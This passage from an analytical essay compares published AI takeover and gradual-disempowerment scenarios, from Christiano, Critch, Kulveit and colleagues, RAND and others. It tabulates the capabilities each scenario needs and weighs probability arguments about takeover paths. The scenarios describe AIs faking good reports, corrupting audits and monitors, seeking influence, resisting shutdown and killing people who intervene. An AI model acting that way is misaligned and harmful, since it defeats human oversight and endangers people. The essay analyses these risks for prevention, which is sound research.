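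The second half of the essay adds AIs that want influence for themselves. Training keeps whatever performs well, and an AI that wants influence has reason to perform well because doing so brings it more influence. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce such AIs, but finds it very plausible that it would by default. At first they would make money for their owners and give sensible advice. Occasionally one would fail badly. For example, an automated company might take its investors' money and disappear. If people became good at stopping small failures, they might never see a medium-sized one alarming enough to make them change course.

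In Christiano's scenario, society eventually depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack then causes a few systems to fail, which disrupts others. The AIs that want influence stop cooperating, because they now gain more by securing power for the aftermath. They need no secret agreement, since each responds to the same opportunity. However, the most influential AIs would also have the most to lose from a collapse, and might try to prevent one. Christiano also describes a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order and nothing happens.

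### A world of good reports

The AIs in Christiano's *Another (outer) alignment failure story* (2021) have no desire for influence and want only what their training rewarded, which is for things to look good to people, both now and in any later investigation. Christiano chose to describe a world in which alignment is somewhat harder, society is more competent and the outcome is worse than he expects.

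AI runs factories, warehouses and shipping, AI investors finance more of them, and armed forces buy drones that AI has designed. People can no longer judge a factory design or an investment, so they go by results, such as whether customers like the products and whether cities survive in war games. Early on, the AIs cheat. One puts its client's savings into a Ponzi scheme. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the city's communications so that everything seems fine.

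People respond sensibly by penalising an AI if a fraud comes to light later, auditing the auditors, and backing up each camera with a hundred others. AIs learn to avoid anything that will ever look bad, and for a long time life is safe and prosperous. But AIs also build the cameras and run the audits. Eventually, people who take a factory apart cannot tell whether it makes consumer goods or weapons without asking another AI. Machines then take over the sensors and data centres, use them to report perfect news forever, and stop or kill anyone who tries to intervene.

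People lose their options in stages before this violence. For some time they can still shut the new factories while experts work out what is going on, but no country dares to do it alone because it would fall behind militarily. This resembles the dependence Cotra describes, and a treaty might end it. Later, nobody can tell which factories need shutting, and AIs would be checking compliance with any treaty. People have probably lost control by then, although every report is still good.

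Christiano guesses that AI would take three to 30 years to turn a slightly strange world into a completely transformed one, and he sets his story near the fast end of that range. He thinks a slower version would be much less frightening, because people would have time to solve the problems. He also doubts that society would be as competent as it is in his story. He thinks AIs might instead commit fraud everywhere, and institutions might break down much earlier.

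### The production web

Andrew Critch, a mathematician who works on AI risk, tells a similar story about companies in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021). It goes roughly as follows:

1. Several technology firms sell AI assistants that can do most of a manager's job. Companies that don't use them fall behind.
2. The most automated companies trade with one another because they negotiate faster. Materials, property, construction and utility companies join with robot manufacturers in a "production web" that needs nothing from companies outside it.
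3. One of these companies develops an AI engineer that improves the AI managers. Within a few years software and robots replace the human workers, who leave with generous pensions.
4. Human banks are too slow, so the companies switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail.
5. Directors can no longer tell whether their companies serve people or merely appease them. Goods are cheap and plentiful, so competition law, which looks for harm to consumers, finds none.
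6. People finally agree that the companies' goals conflict with human survival, but the facilities are now well defended and everybody depends on them. The companies gradually use up farmland, drinking water and oxygen.

Critch also gives a version in which AI replaces engineers before managers, and another in which banks automate and keep up. In the banking version, regulators demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the companies and boom. All the versions end the same way, and Critch concludes that competition drives the process whichever company takes each step, so fixing or closing one company would not stop it.

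The second step requires something close to the self-sufficient industry that Lee thinks is decades away. Trials such as Luna's shop don't test the later steps.

Christiano, who had written a similar story, asked why the shareholders would lose out. If each AI served its company's owners, it could win contracts and build factories as fast as any rival and still hand over the proceeds when asked. Critch answered that boards would give up their regular checks on the AI because the checks slowed the company down, even though each board wished the others would keep theirs. The AI's decisions would then drift from what the owners wanted. If each round of delegation preserved 99 percent of what they wanted, 100 rounds would preserve about 37 percent (0.99^100), assuming that errors build up and nobody corrects them. Christiano would call an AI that drifted so far misaligned, while Critch treats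 alignment as a matter of degree. Their disagreement is partly about words, but it affects whether researchers should work mainly on individual AIs or on agreements between companies and countries.

Competition might also favour owners who reinvest everything and consume nothing. Christiano thinks this effect is weak. Suppose wealth grows in proportion to the fraction of income that owners reinvest. If most owners reinvest a fraction S and one small group reinvests s, then by the time the economy has grown G-fold, the group keeps

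G^(s/S − 1)

of its original share. With 10,000-fold growth and S at 99 percent, a group that reinvests 95 percent keeps about 69 percent of its share. A group that reinvests only half keeps about 1 percent, but is still roughly 100 times richer than when it started. People could therefore lose almost all their relative power this way without becoming poor, as long as their property rights held. Critch expects the larger advantage to come from speed, because companies that never wait for a human can act sooner.

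### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need human labour and participation. A company that needs workers has to pay them, and how they spend their wages influences what other companies make. A government that depends on its citizens' work has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If its revenue came mainly from taxes on AI profits, it would have much less reason to represent them.

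Culture has also depended on people. A group whose beliefs stopped its members from farming or raising children would shrink, and its beliefs would usually become less common. If machines did the work, a society could hold such beliefs for much longer without getting poorer.

These changes could reinforce one another. For example, people who had lost their economic value might try to organise politically, but a state with great AI influence over culture could make that harder. Kulveit and colleagues think the resulting loss of influence could be global and permanent, and could plausibly lead to extinction because people need substantial resources to live well. This could happen without any AI seeking power. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

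States that live on oil revenue are a partial test of what happens when a government depends less on ordinary taxes. Many are autocracies that spend heavily on keeping their citizens quiet. But Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can survive the change for decades. Norway still needs its people to work, run the ministries and serve in the army, however, so it is a much milder case than full automation.

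### Criticisms and replies

People would lose their wages under full automation, but not necessarily their wealth. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) argues that humans would still own the capital, so income from AI labour would flow to them. If AIs somehow earned wages, governments could tax those at more than 50 percent. Wealth would become very concentrated, but humans would still own it. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2025) accepts this as a possible future, and perhaps the closest to a good one from a purely human point of view, but denies that owning capital is enough to secure it.

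Christiano's 2019 story suggests that owning property might not keep people in control. His investors own shares in very profitable companies, but their AI advisers manipulate them into thinking they have had an effect on the world. AIs might also run the courts and police that protect property. These worries are reasonable, but they require AIs that deceive their clients or disobey the law. That supports the critic's broader claim that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment either depend on misalignment or leave a few humans in charge.

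According to the same critique, moderately misaligned AI probably would not last long enough to cause a gradual decline. During the decline, millions of AIs would be doing alignment research. If they were aligned enough to help, each generation would be better aligned than the last. If they sabotaged the research, the danger would be the familiar one of power-seeking AI. The critique also describes a world where moderate misalignment does last. About 20 companies compete to sell the most advanced AI, and users who give slightly misaligned AIs more freedom get ahead. These users come to believe that AIs deserve resources for their own projects, and they prefer AIs that play down the risks. I find this version more plausible than the production web because it explains why people would fail to correct a problem they could see.

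A gradual process should also give people time to respond, but *Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment* raises the possibility that a society whose ability to reason had already declined would not recognise the problem or coordinate against it. On this view, the paper by Kulveit and colleagues assumes that today's institutions are aligned enough with people to correct themselves.

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences makes almost the opposite complaint, that gradual stories leave out conflict. In Kulveit and colleagues' story, feedback only makes things worse, and society slides towards disaster without serious opposition. But people act on what they expect, as when frightened customers ruin a sound bank by withdrawing their money. People who expect very powerful AI could therefore cause an abrupt social break, which Jedlička calls a social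 singularity, before the technology arrives.

South Korean unions objected to special zones before any existed, which fits this account. Christiano includes popular movements for reform, but they are poorly directed and fail. Opposition could also make matters worse, because Christiano expects a breakdown to come during a war or some other crisis, and a violent struggle over AI might be that crisis.

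### Slow erosion followed by a sudden takeover

The gradual and sudden stories can be combined. People first lose their skills, bargaining power and independent information, and a misaligned AI later attacks a society that can barely resist. In AI 2027, for example, officials come to rely on Agent-5 long before its successor kills anyone. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a related pattern in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. In its pathway, AI displaces workers who then cannot afford basic necessities. A basic income would deal with that poverty, but recipients would depend on a government that had little need of them.

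In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a co-author writes that part of the reason to care about gradual disempowerment is that it raises the risk of takeover, much as a race between developers does. Suppose a takeover has a 5 percent chance in a healthy society and a 25 percent chance in a weakened one. If there is a 40 percent chance that society weakens, the overall risk is 13 percent, compared with 5 percent if people prevent the weakening. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a slow weakening could be worth preventing even if it never disempowered anyone by itself.

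When the two stories are combined, the erosion no longer has to destroy all human influence, and the AI no longer has to defeat an alert and united humanity. But the erosion and the attack both have to happen, and a society that noticed the erosion might recover before any AI was ready to attack.

A sudden attack could still matter after people had lost control, because it could make a temporary loss permanent. Sienicki and Sienicki define disempowerment as lasting only if people have no realistic way back. People who had handed most decisions to AI might still recover through a political revolt, or because one country had kept control of its own systems, and an attack could remove these last chances. In the comments on Christiano's 2019 post, Shulman imagined a patchwork in which AIs had taken over the United States and China while Japan's AI and robot army still obeyed people. In that scenario,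 an attack on Japan could end the human control that remained.

If people could no longer realistically take back control of the economy, they would have lost control before any attack. Christiano argued that by the time robot armies are killing everyone, the chance to prevent it is long gone, so people should look for the failure earlier. I think he is right about prevention, but an attack could still determine whether eight billion people survive.

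### Whether aligned AIs would prevent the harm

Christiano presents his stories as what happens if people fail to make AIs that try to do what their users want. Aligned AIs would prevent most of the harm in them. An honest auditor would tell people that the reports had become meaningless, and an aligned AI general would obey the order to stand down. There would also be no misaligned AI to carry out the sudden attack in the combined story.

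Shulman argued that in the production web scenario, honest AI advisers would warn governments long before the air ran out. A handful of powers could then force companies to slow down, and would be strongly motivated to, just as they have so far avoided nuclear war. Critch was less confident. In 2021 he saw at least a 10 percent chance that competing cultures would gradually give up control of AI until humanity died out. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, like Shulman, doubts that a few dozen political leaders and executives with truthful AI could all lose power against their will. Its guess is that such a loss is ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of human power or a catastrophe from misalignment.

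In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Zvi Mowshowitz gives the name "Phase 2" to the problem that remains after people solve alignment and prevent catastrophic misuse. In the comments on that post, one of the paper's authors says, tentatively, that even fully aligned AI representatives might fail to solve collective problems. Several small states in an arms race might each have an excellent AI diplomat and still be unable to agree, because smarter diplomats can make cleverer threats and binding commitments. The author thinks the crux is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone becomes more intelligent.

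An agreement is also less likely to hold when more parties have to keep it. If each has an independent 95 percent chance of keeping it, two parties both do so about 90 percent of the time, while 20 all do so only about 36 percent of the time. This supports Shulman's view as long as a few governments can control everyone else, and Critch's if many companies or countries can build equally powerful AI.

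An AI could weaken human authority even without competition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that a single AI with a correctly specified goal of promoting human welfare might find it rational to leave people formally in charge while removing their actual power. For example, an AI might run a city's water supply better than the city's officials could. Each time they overruled it, the water would get slightly worse, so the AI would have a reason to make sure their decisions rarely made a difference. Whether this AI counts as aligned depends on whether people wanted only good water or also wanted to keep the final say. Designers could give weight to the final say, but they would have to decide how much water quality to give up for it.

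It also matters whom the AI serves. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests, and that handing decisions to aligned AI could be much better than leaving them with selfish and often incompetent humans. But an AI that faithfully served only a government's leaders could help them ignore citizens whose work they no longer needed. Most people would then lose their influence to other humans, even though every AI did what its owner wanted.

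## Which capabilities the stories need

In the gradual stories, no secret weapon is needed for people to lose control, and U3 doesn't need an economic zone. The table compares 13 stories by which capabilities each one doesn't need. C stands for loss of control and E for human extinction that the AI survives.

"Needed" means the plot as written would fail without the item, and "helpful" means the item makes success faster or safer. "Absent" covers items that are missing or play no part in the outcome. Weapons include any the AI makes itself. Human helpers are people who work for the AI or keep its computers running, knowingly or not. Official trust can come from a government or from the AI's developer or owners. Shulman described a takeover, not an extinction, so the E marks in his rows show what his AIs would need to carry on without people. All the marks are judgements, and readers could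 dispute several.

| Story | Economic zones | Robot factories | Own supply chain | Control of weapons | AI-run firms | Legal standing | Human helpers | Official trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race ending | Helpful (E) | Needed (E) | Needed (E) | Helpful (C), needed (E) | Helpful (C) | Absent | Needed (C, E) | Needed (C, E) |
| AI 2027, slowdown ending, for the Chinese government | Helpful (C) | Helpful (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) |
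| Veld's contest between AIs | Absent | Absent | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C) | Needed (C) |
| Tegmark's Prometheus | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C) | Absent | Needed (C) | Needed (C) |
| Clymer's U3 | Absent | Needed (E) | Needed (E) | Helpful (C), needed (E) | Helpful (C, E) | Absent | Needed (C, E) | Needed (C) |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's Sable | Absent | Needed (E) | Needed (E) | Helpful (C, E) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C, E) | Needed (C) |
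| Karnofsky's AI headquarters | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Helpful (C) | Absent | Needed (C) | Helpful (C) |
| Shulman, early attack | Helpful (E) | Needed (E) | Needed (E) | Needed (C) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C, E) | Needed (C) |
| Shulman, late attack | Absent | Helpful (C), needed (E) | Needed (E) | Needed (C) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C, E) | Needed (C) |
| Christiano, 2019 | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) |
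| Christiano, 2021 | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) |
| Critch's production web | Helpful (C) | Helpful (C), needed (E) | Helpful (C), needed (E) | Helpful (C) | Needed (C, E) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) |
| Kulveit and colleagues' gradual disempowerment | Absent | Helpful (C) | Absent | Helpful (C) | Needed (C) | Absent | Absent | Needed (C) |

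No story needs an economic zone, and none gives an AI legal standing, presumably because a company with human directors already provides most of the same benefits. Six stories need robot factories and a supply chain, though only for extinction, and Sable's factories are microscopic. Only Shulman's two versions need weapons for loss of control. In the late version, the takeover is an army ignoring its orders, and in the early one, the AIs are openly hostile and have to deter governments from bombing them. Critch's companies don't need weapons even for extinction, because they use up the water and oxygen.

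The AI needs to be trusted in 12 of the 13 stories. Karnofsky's is the exception, because his AIs could rely on their numbers and on paid or deceived allies. The count is weaker evidence than it looks, because three of the stories come from the AI Futures Project, two from Christiano and two from Shulman, and writers may find a trusted AI easier to write about. The trust required also varies a lot. Agent-5 needs a captured government, while Sable only needs a developer that leaves it running overnight without watching closely.

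### Removing one capability at a time

AI 2027 and Clymer's story are useful to compare because the AI waits in AI 2027, while U3, the AI in Clymer's story, strikes early. The table shows whether each outcome would still happen if one capability were missing. Some people survive in domes in Clymer's story, so the extinction results for U3 show whether it could kill them too and keep operating.

| Removed | AI 2027: loss of control | AI 2027: extinction the AI survives | U3: loss of control | U3: extinction it survives |
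|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic zones | Yes | Yes, but later | Yes, U3 has none | Yes, U3 has none |
| Robot factories | Yes | Only if people build enough robots | Yes | No |
| Own supply chain | Yes | Only while stocks last | Yes | Only while stocks last |
| Control of weapons | Probably, but perhaps not for good | Doubtful | Probably, but perhaps not for good | No |
| AI-run firms | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful |
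| Legal standing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Human helpers | No | No | No | No |
| Official trust | No | No | Probably not | Probably not |

Kokotajlo and colleagues effectively test the importance of official trust in their slowdown ending, where the same industry develops but Americans keep control. The takeover in their story therefore depends on the committee's vote, not on the factories.

The answer is less certain for U3. If OpenEye had never let U3 write its code or manage its security, U3 would have had to break in. Withholding trust doesn't guarantee containment, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face got around their isolation even though they had been trusted only with a test. But OpenEye's monitors would still have worked at first and could easily have caught U3.

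Weapons are the capability whose necessity is hardest to judge. Agent-5 has none in December 2027, when humans supposedly have their last chance to keep control. But if Agent-5 never got weapons, voters elected a hostile president in November 2028, and soldiers cut the power the following spring, December 2027 would not have been the last chance. In their summary, Kokotajlo and colleagues say the captured government is "very unlikely" to shut the AI down, so a shutdown remains possible. Once the AI has weapons, no later government can shut it down, even if it wants to.

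The case of an AI with factories but no weapons is also artificial, since an industry that can make a million robots a month can make drones. If Consensus-1 had only factories, it would have to crowd people out with pollution and construction, and people with working armies would probably fight back long before they all died.

The effect of removing human helpers depends on who they are. Without technicians, the AI in either story would stop when its hardware failed, probably long before it had robots to do the repairs. But every AI already has technicians, so this help requires no further integration. If U3 kept its technicians but lost the people it hires, deceives or shelters, it could still control its developer's computers but could not build its bases. Agent-5 hardly needs secret recruits, because people work for it openly.

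Removing the robot factories from the AI 2027 scenario might not save the people in it if human companies made robots anyway. In a paper on robots and advanced AI, analysts at RAND raise the possibility that millions of robots in use around the world could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Human buyers would then have paid for the robots that the AI could use for maintenance. Those robots would have to be able to repair power lines, chip plants and one another, which warehouse robots couldn't do.

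So in both stories humans can lose control long before the AI could survive without them. Some forecasts also put the loss of control first. Amadori and colleagues cite a post by the researcher David Dalrymple, who thought an irrecoverable loss of control might be one to five years away but human extinction 10 to 20 years away.

### RAND's extinction study

RAND's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is one of the few attempts to work out what an AI would need by starting from methods of killing rather than from a story. Vermeer, who worked on it, writes in Scientific American that the team set out to disprove the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to or how likely that was, and examined three threats that people already regard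 as existential.

Vermeer and his colleagues found no plausible way for an AI to cause human extinction with nuclear weapons. Vermeer writes that even if an AI could launch all of the world's more than 12,000 warheads, some people would survive the fallout and nuclear winter because humans are so numerous and widely spread.

The RAND team was less sure about engineered pandemics. According to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), which quotes the report at length, the team couldn't determine whether a pandemic was a likely extinction risk but couldn't rule it out. The main obstacle for the AI is that some communities would isolate themselves, and the AI would have to reach them after the society that supported it had begun to collapse.

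The third threat was deliberately heating the planet with industrial gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. The authors called this a true extinction threat that could falsify their hypothesis, although they found it unclear what AI would contribute. They also noted that an attacker might combine methods, so no single method would have to kill everyone.

These findings are less reassuring than the main conclusion that extinction would be very hard to bring about. One of the three threats may have disproved the hypothesis, and another remained open. The word "conclusively" also sets a high bar, and a scenario can be worth worrying about without meeting it. Even if the hypothesis had survived, we would have learned little about the size of the risk.

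Three of RAND's four requirements, listed near the start, roughly match columns in the table. The other, the objective of causing extinction, has no column because it concerns the AI's goals rather than its integration. Control of physical systems covers weapons and robot factories, and survival without human maintainers covers robot factories and a supply chain. An AI would use persuasion and concealment to gain human helpers and official trust.

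RAND's list doesn't include zones, AI-run firms or legal standing, and no story in the table requires zones or legal standing. RAND and Critch disagree about whether extinction has to be the objective. RAND considered extinction implausible in the three scenarios it studied unless somebody intended it. In Critch's story nobody intends it, and people die because they need the same air and water that the companies use for production. RAND didn't examine a scenario of this kind, so its finding isn't evidence against his.

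Vermeer says an AI lacking any of the four capabilities would fail. I think this is too strong for one of them, the ability to survive without maintainers. The Sociable lists only three capabilities as the minimum for the heating scenario: organising large-scale manufacturing, hiding what is going on, and wanting extinction. Leaving out survival makes sense because the gases persist for centuries, so the damage could continue after the AI's last server had failed. An AI would need upkeep to survive human extinction or to hunt down survivors, but not necessarily to cause extinction.

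*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* criticizes RAND for expecting an AI to need capable robots when it could hire people. Judging by the passages The Sociable quotes, this criticism is only partly fair. RAND's report accepts that an AI could act in the physical world with human help instead of robots. The AI does need robots later, when the people who maintained it are dying.

The reply's point about time is stronger. An AI that had already taken control could acquire RAND's four capabilities one by one, with people's help, as Consensus-1 does. The list is therefore a good guide to what an AI must have on the day it attacks, but people could have reason to worry before it has all four.

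Most of the requirements would also change if people used AI as a weapon, a danger that Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) separates from losing control of AI. A human group would have its own objective and could do the physical work itself, so it would need much less integration than a misaligned AI acting alone.

### Where the failure-mode analysis agrees

In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki asked which barriers would have to fail for a first fault to become a permanent disaster, rather than starting with weapons or a plot. They call this failure-mode analysis, but unlike engineers using the standard method, they don't score how likely each failure is.

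They agree with the pattern in the table that extinction needs its own explanation. Showing that an AI could wreck the world economy or take over its institutions does not show that it could kill people who live far from both. They also agree that people could lose control for good without an acute disaster, as in the gradual stories.

They add an outcome that the table leaves out, irreversible civilisational collapse, in which people survive but can never rebuild. Clymer's story might lead to this outcome. If U3's own machines broke down after the pandemic, the survivors would be free of U3 but might not recover. The plot would have failed but still caused a catastrophe. Sienicki and Sienicki warn, though, that a long collapse may not be permanent and that recovery can be unlikely but still possible.

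They examine five properties of an AI acting by itself: capability, autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence. They treat weak safeguards as a separate factor. Access, meaning what the AI is connected to and permitted to do, covers most of what the table's columns describe. Persistence matters for any plan that takes time, although they note that a single consequential action could do harm without it. That exception fits the heating scenario better than RAND's requirement that an AI have all four capabilities.

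They do not treat the five properties as a checklist. A system with little autonomy could help a malicious user, for example, and a narrow system could be dangerous if it controlled something important. They would probably object to the word "needed" in the table for the same reason. They would be right if it applied to every possible takeover, but it applies only to the plot in that row.

Their most useful contribution may be to split the risk of a permanent disaster into a part that passes through a civilisation-scale catastrophe and a part that doesn't. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an AI-caused catastrophe has a 10 percent chance, and people avoid permanent loss in 80 percent of such cases. The catastrophe then contributes 0.10 × (1 − 0.80), or 2 percent. If there is also a 6 percent chance that people permanently lose control without a catastrophe, the total is 8 percent.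 A study of mass killing alone, such as RAND's, would leave out three quarters of the risk in this example.

### Many steps against many paths

Sceptics often point to the number of things that have to go right for the AI. If a takeover requires five steps, and each has a 70 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all five is

0.7^5 ≈ 0.17.

Steckler's doubts about an AI overcoming every military obstacle take this form. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that any single story is unlikely, but reply in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies that many paths lead to the same place. If there are five independent paths, each with a 17 percent chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is

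1 − (1 − 0.17)^5 ≈ 0.6.

The same estimate for each step can therefore support either conclusion, depending on how many paths there are and how they are related.

The sceptic's method of multiplying the probabilities of each step is valid only if every step is necessary, and the removal test suggests that many are not. Including the chances that governments create AI-run zones and that courts recognise AI property would give AI 2027 a very low probability, but the story works without either. Long, detailed stories are especially easy to misjudge in this way. Leaving out the details doesn't solve the problem, because *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* criticises discussions of these risks for lacking concrete, step-by-step accounts.

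An AI might also get a second try at each step. With a 70 percent chance of success per try, each step would succeed 91 percent of the time and all five would succeed about 62 percent of the time. Retrying works for steps that can fail quietly, such as persuading an official or finding a flaw in a server, but not for a coup, because people would know about the first attempt.

The argument from many paths has a matching weakness, which is that the paths must be independent. They are not independent if they share steps. Suppose each of five paths still has five steps at 70 percent, but the same k steps appear in all of them. The chance that at least one path succeeds is

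0.7^k × [1 − (1 − 0.7^(5−k))^5].

| Steps that all five paths share | Chance that at least one path succeeds |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| One | 52% |
| Two | 43% |
| Three | 33% |
| Four | 24% |
| All five | 17% |

Adding more paths to takeover can't raise their combined chance above the chance that all the steps they share succeed. With three shared steps, each with a 70 percent chance, that limit is 0.7^3, or about 34 percent.

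For an AI to survive human extinction, it must be able to maintain itself without humans. All six stories marked E for robot factories in the table also need a supply chain, even though one AI waits for governments to build it and another attacks early and then tries to rebuild. If Lee is right that self-sufficient AI has less than a 10 percent chance of arriving within 20 years, the chance that any story of AI outliving humanity comes true in that time is also below 10 percent.

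But upkeep might have several solutions. An AI could inherit a robot industry, live on salvaged parts until it had built one, or use biotechnology. If each option had an independent 30 percent chance of working, at least one would work about 66 percent of the time. But salvage and a robot industry both require robots that can repair and build other robots, so they would tend to fail together. Only biotechnology looks even roughly independent of the others.

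Loss of control doesn't require this step, because people do the upkeep. The argument from many paths is therefore stronger for loss of control than for extinction, though the paths to loss of control also share some steps. In *Why did you pick this setup?*, from If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares list other ways their story could begin. A breakthrough in learning or memory might produce much more general AI. Progress might stall for a decade until someone found a better algorithm. Or AI might gradually spread through the economy, as in the alternative described earlier.

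These beginnings differ in their timing and technology, but all three require an AI that is capable enough to win, has goals nobody intended, and isn't stopped in time. If any of these conditions is unlikely, all three beginnings are unlikely. Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that the arguments in the first part of their book establish these conditions, and that the stories were never meant to. They also say that optimistic stories tend to make the AI either unrealistically easy to align or unrealistically powerless. An optimist would dispute "unrealistically", but that would be a disagreement about the same conditions, and more stories that take them for granted wouldn't help settle it.

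Shared steps are also the best places to intervene. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that blocking one pathway may leave others open. In the example with one shared step, halving the chance of a step on only one path lowers the total chance from 52 to about 49 percent, while halving the chance of the shared step lowers it to 26 percent. Keeping chip plants and power stations dependent on human staff would target a step shared by scenarios in which the AI survives human extinction. It would do much less to prevent loss of control, because the staff might keep working for an AI that their own government had told them to trust.
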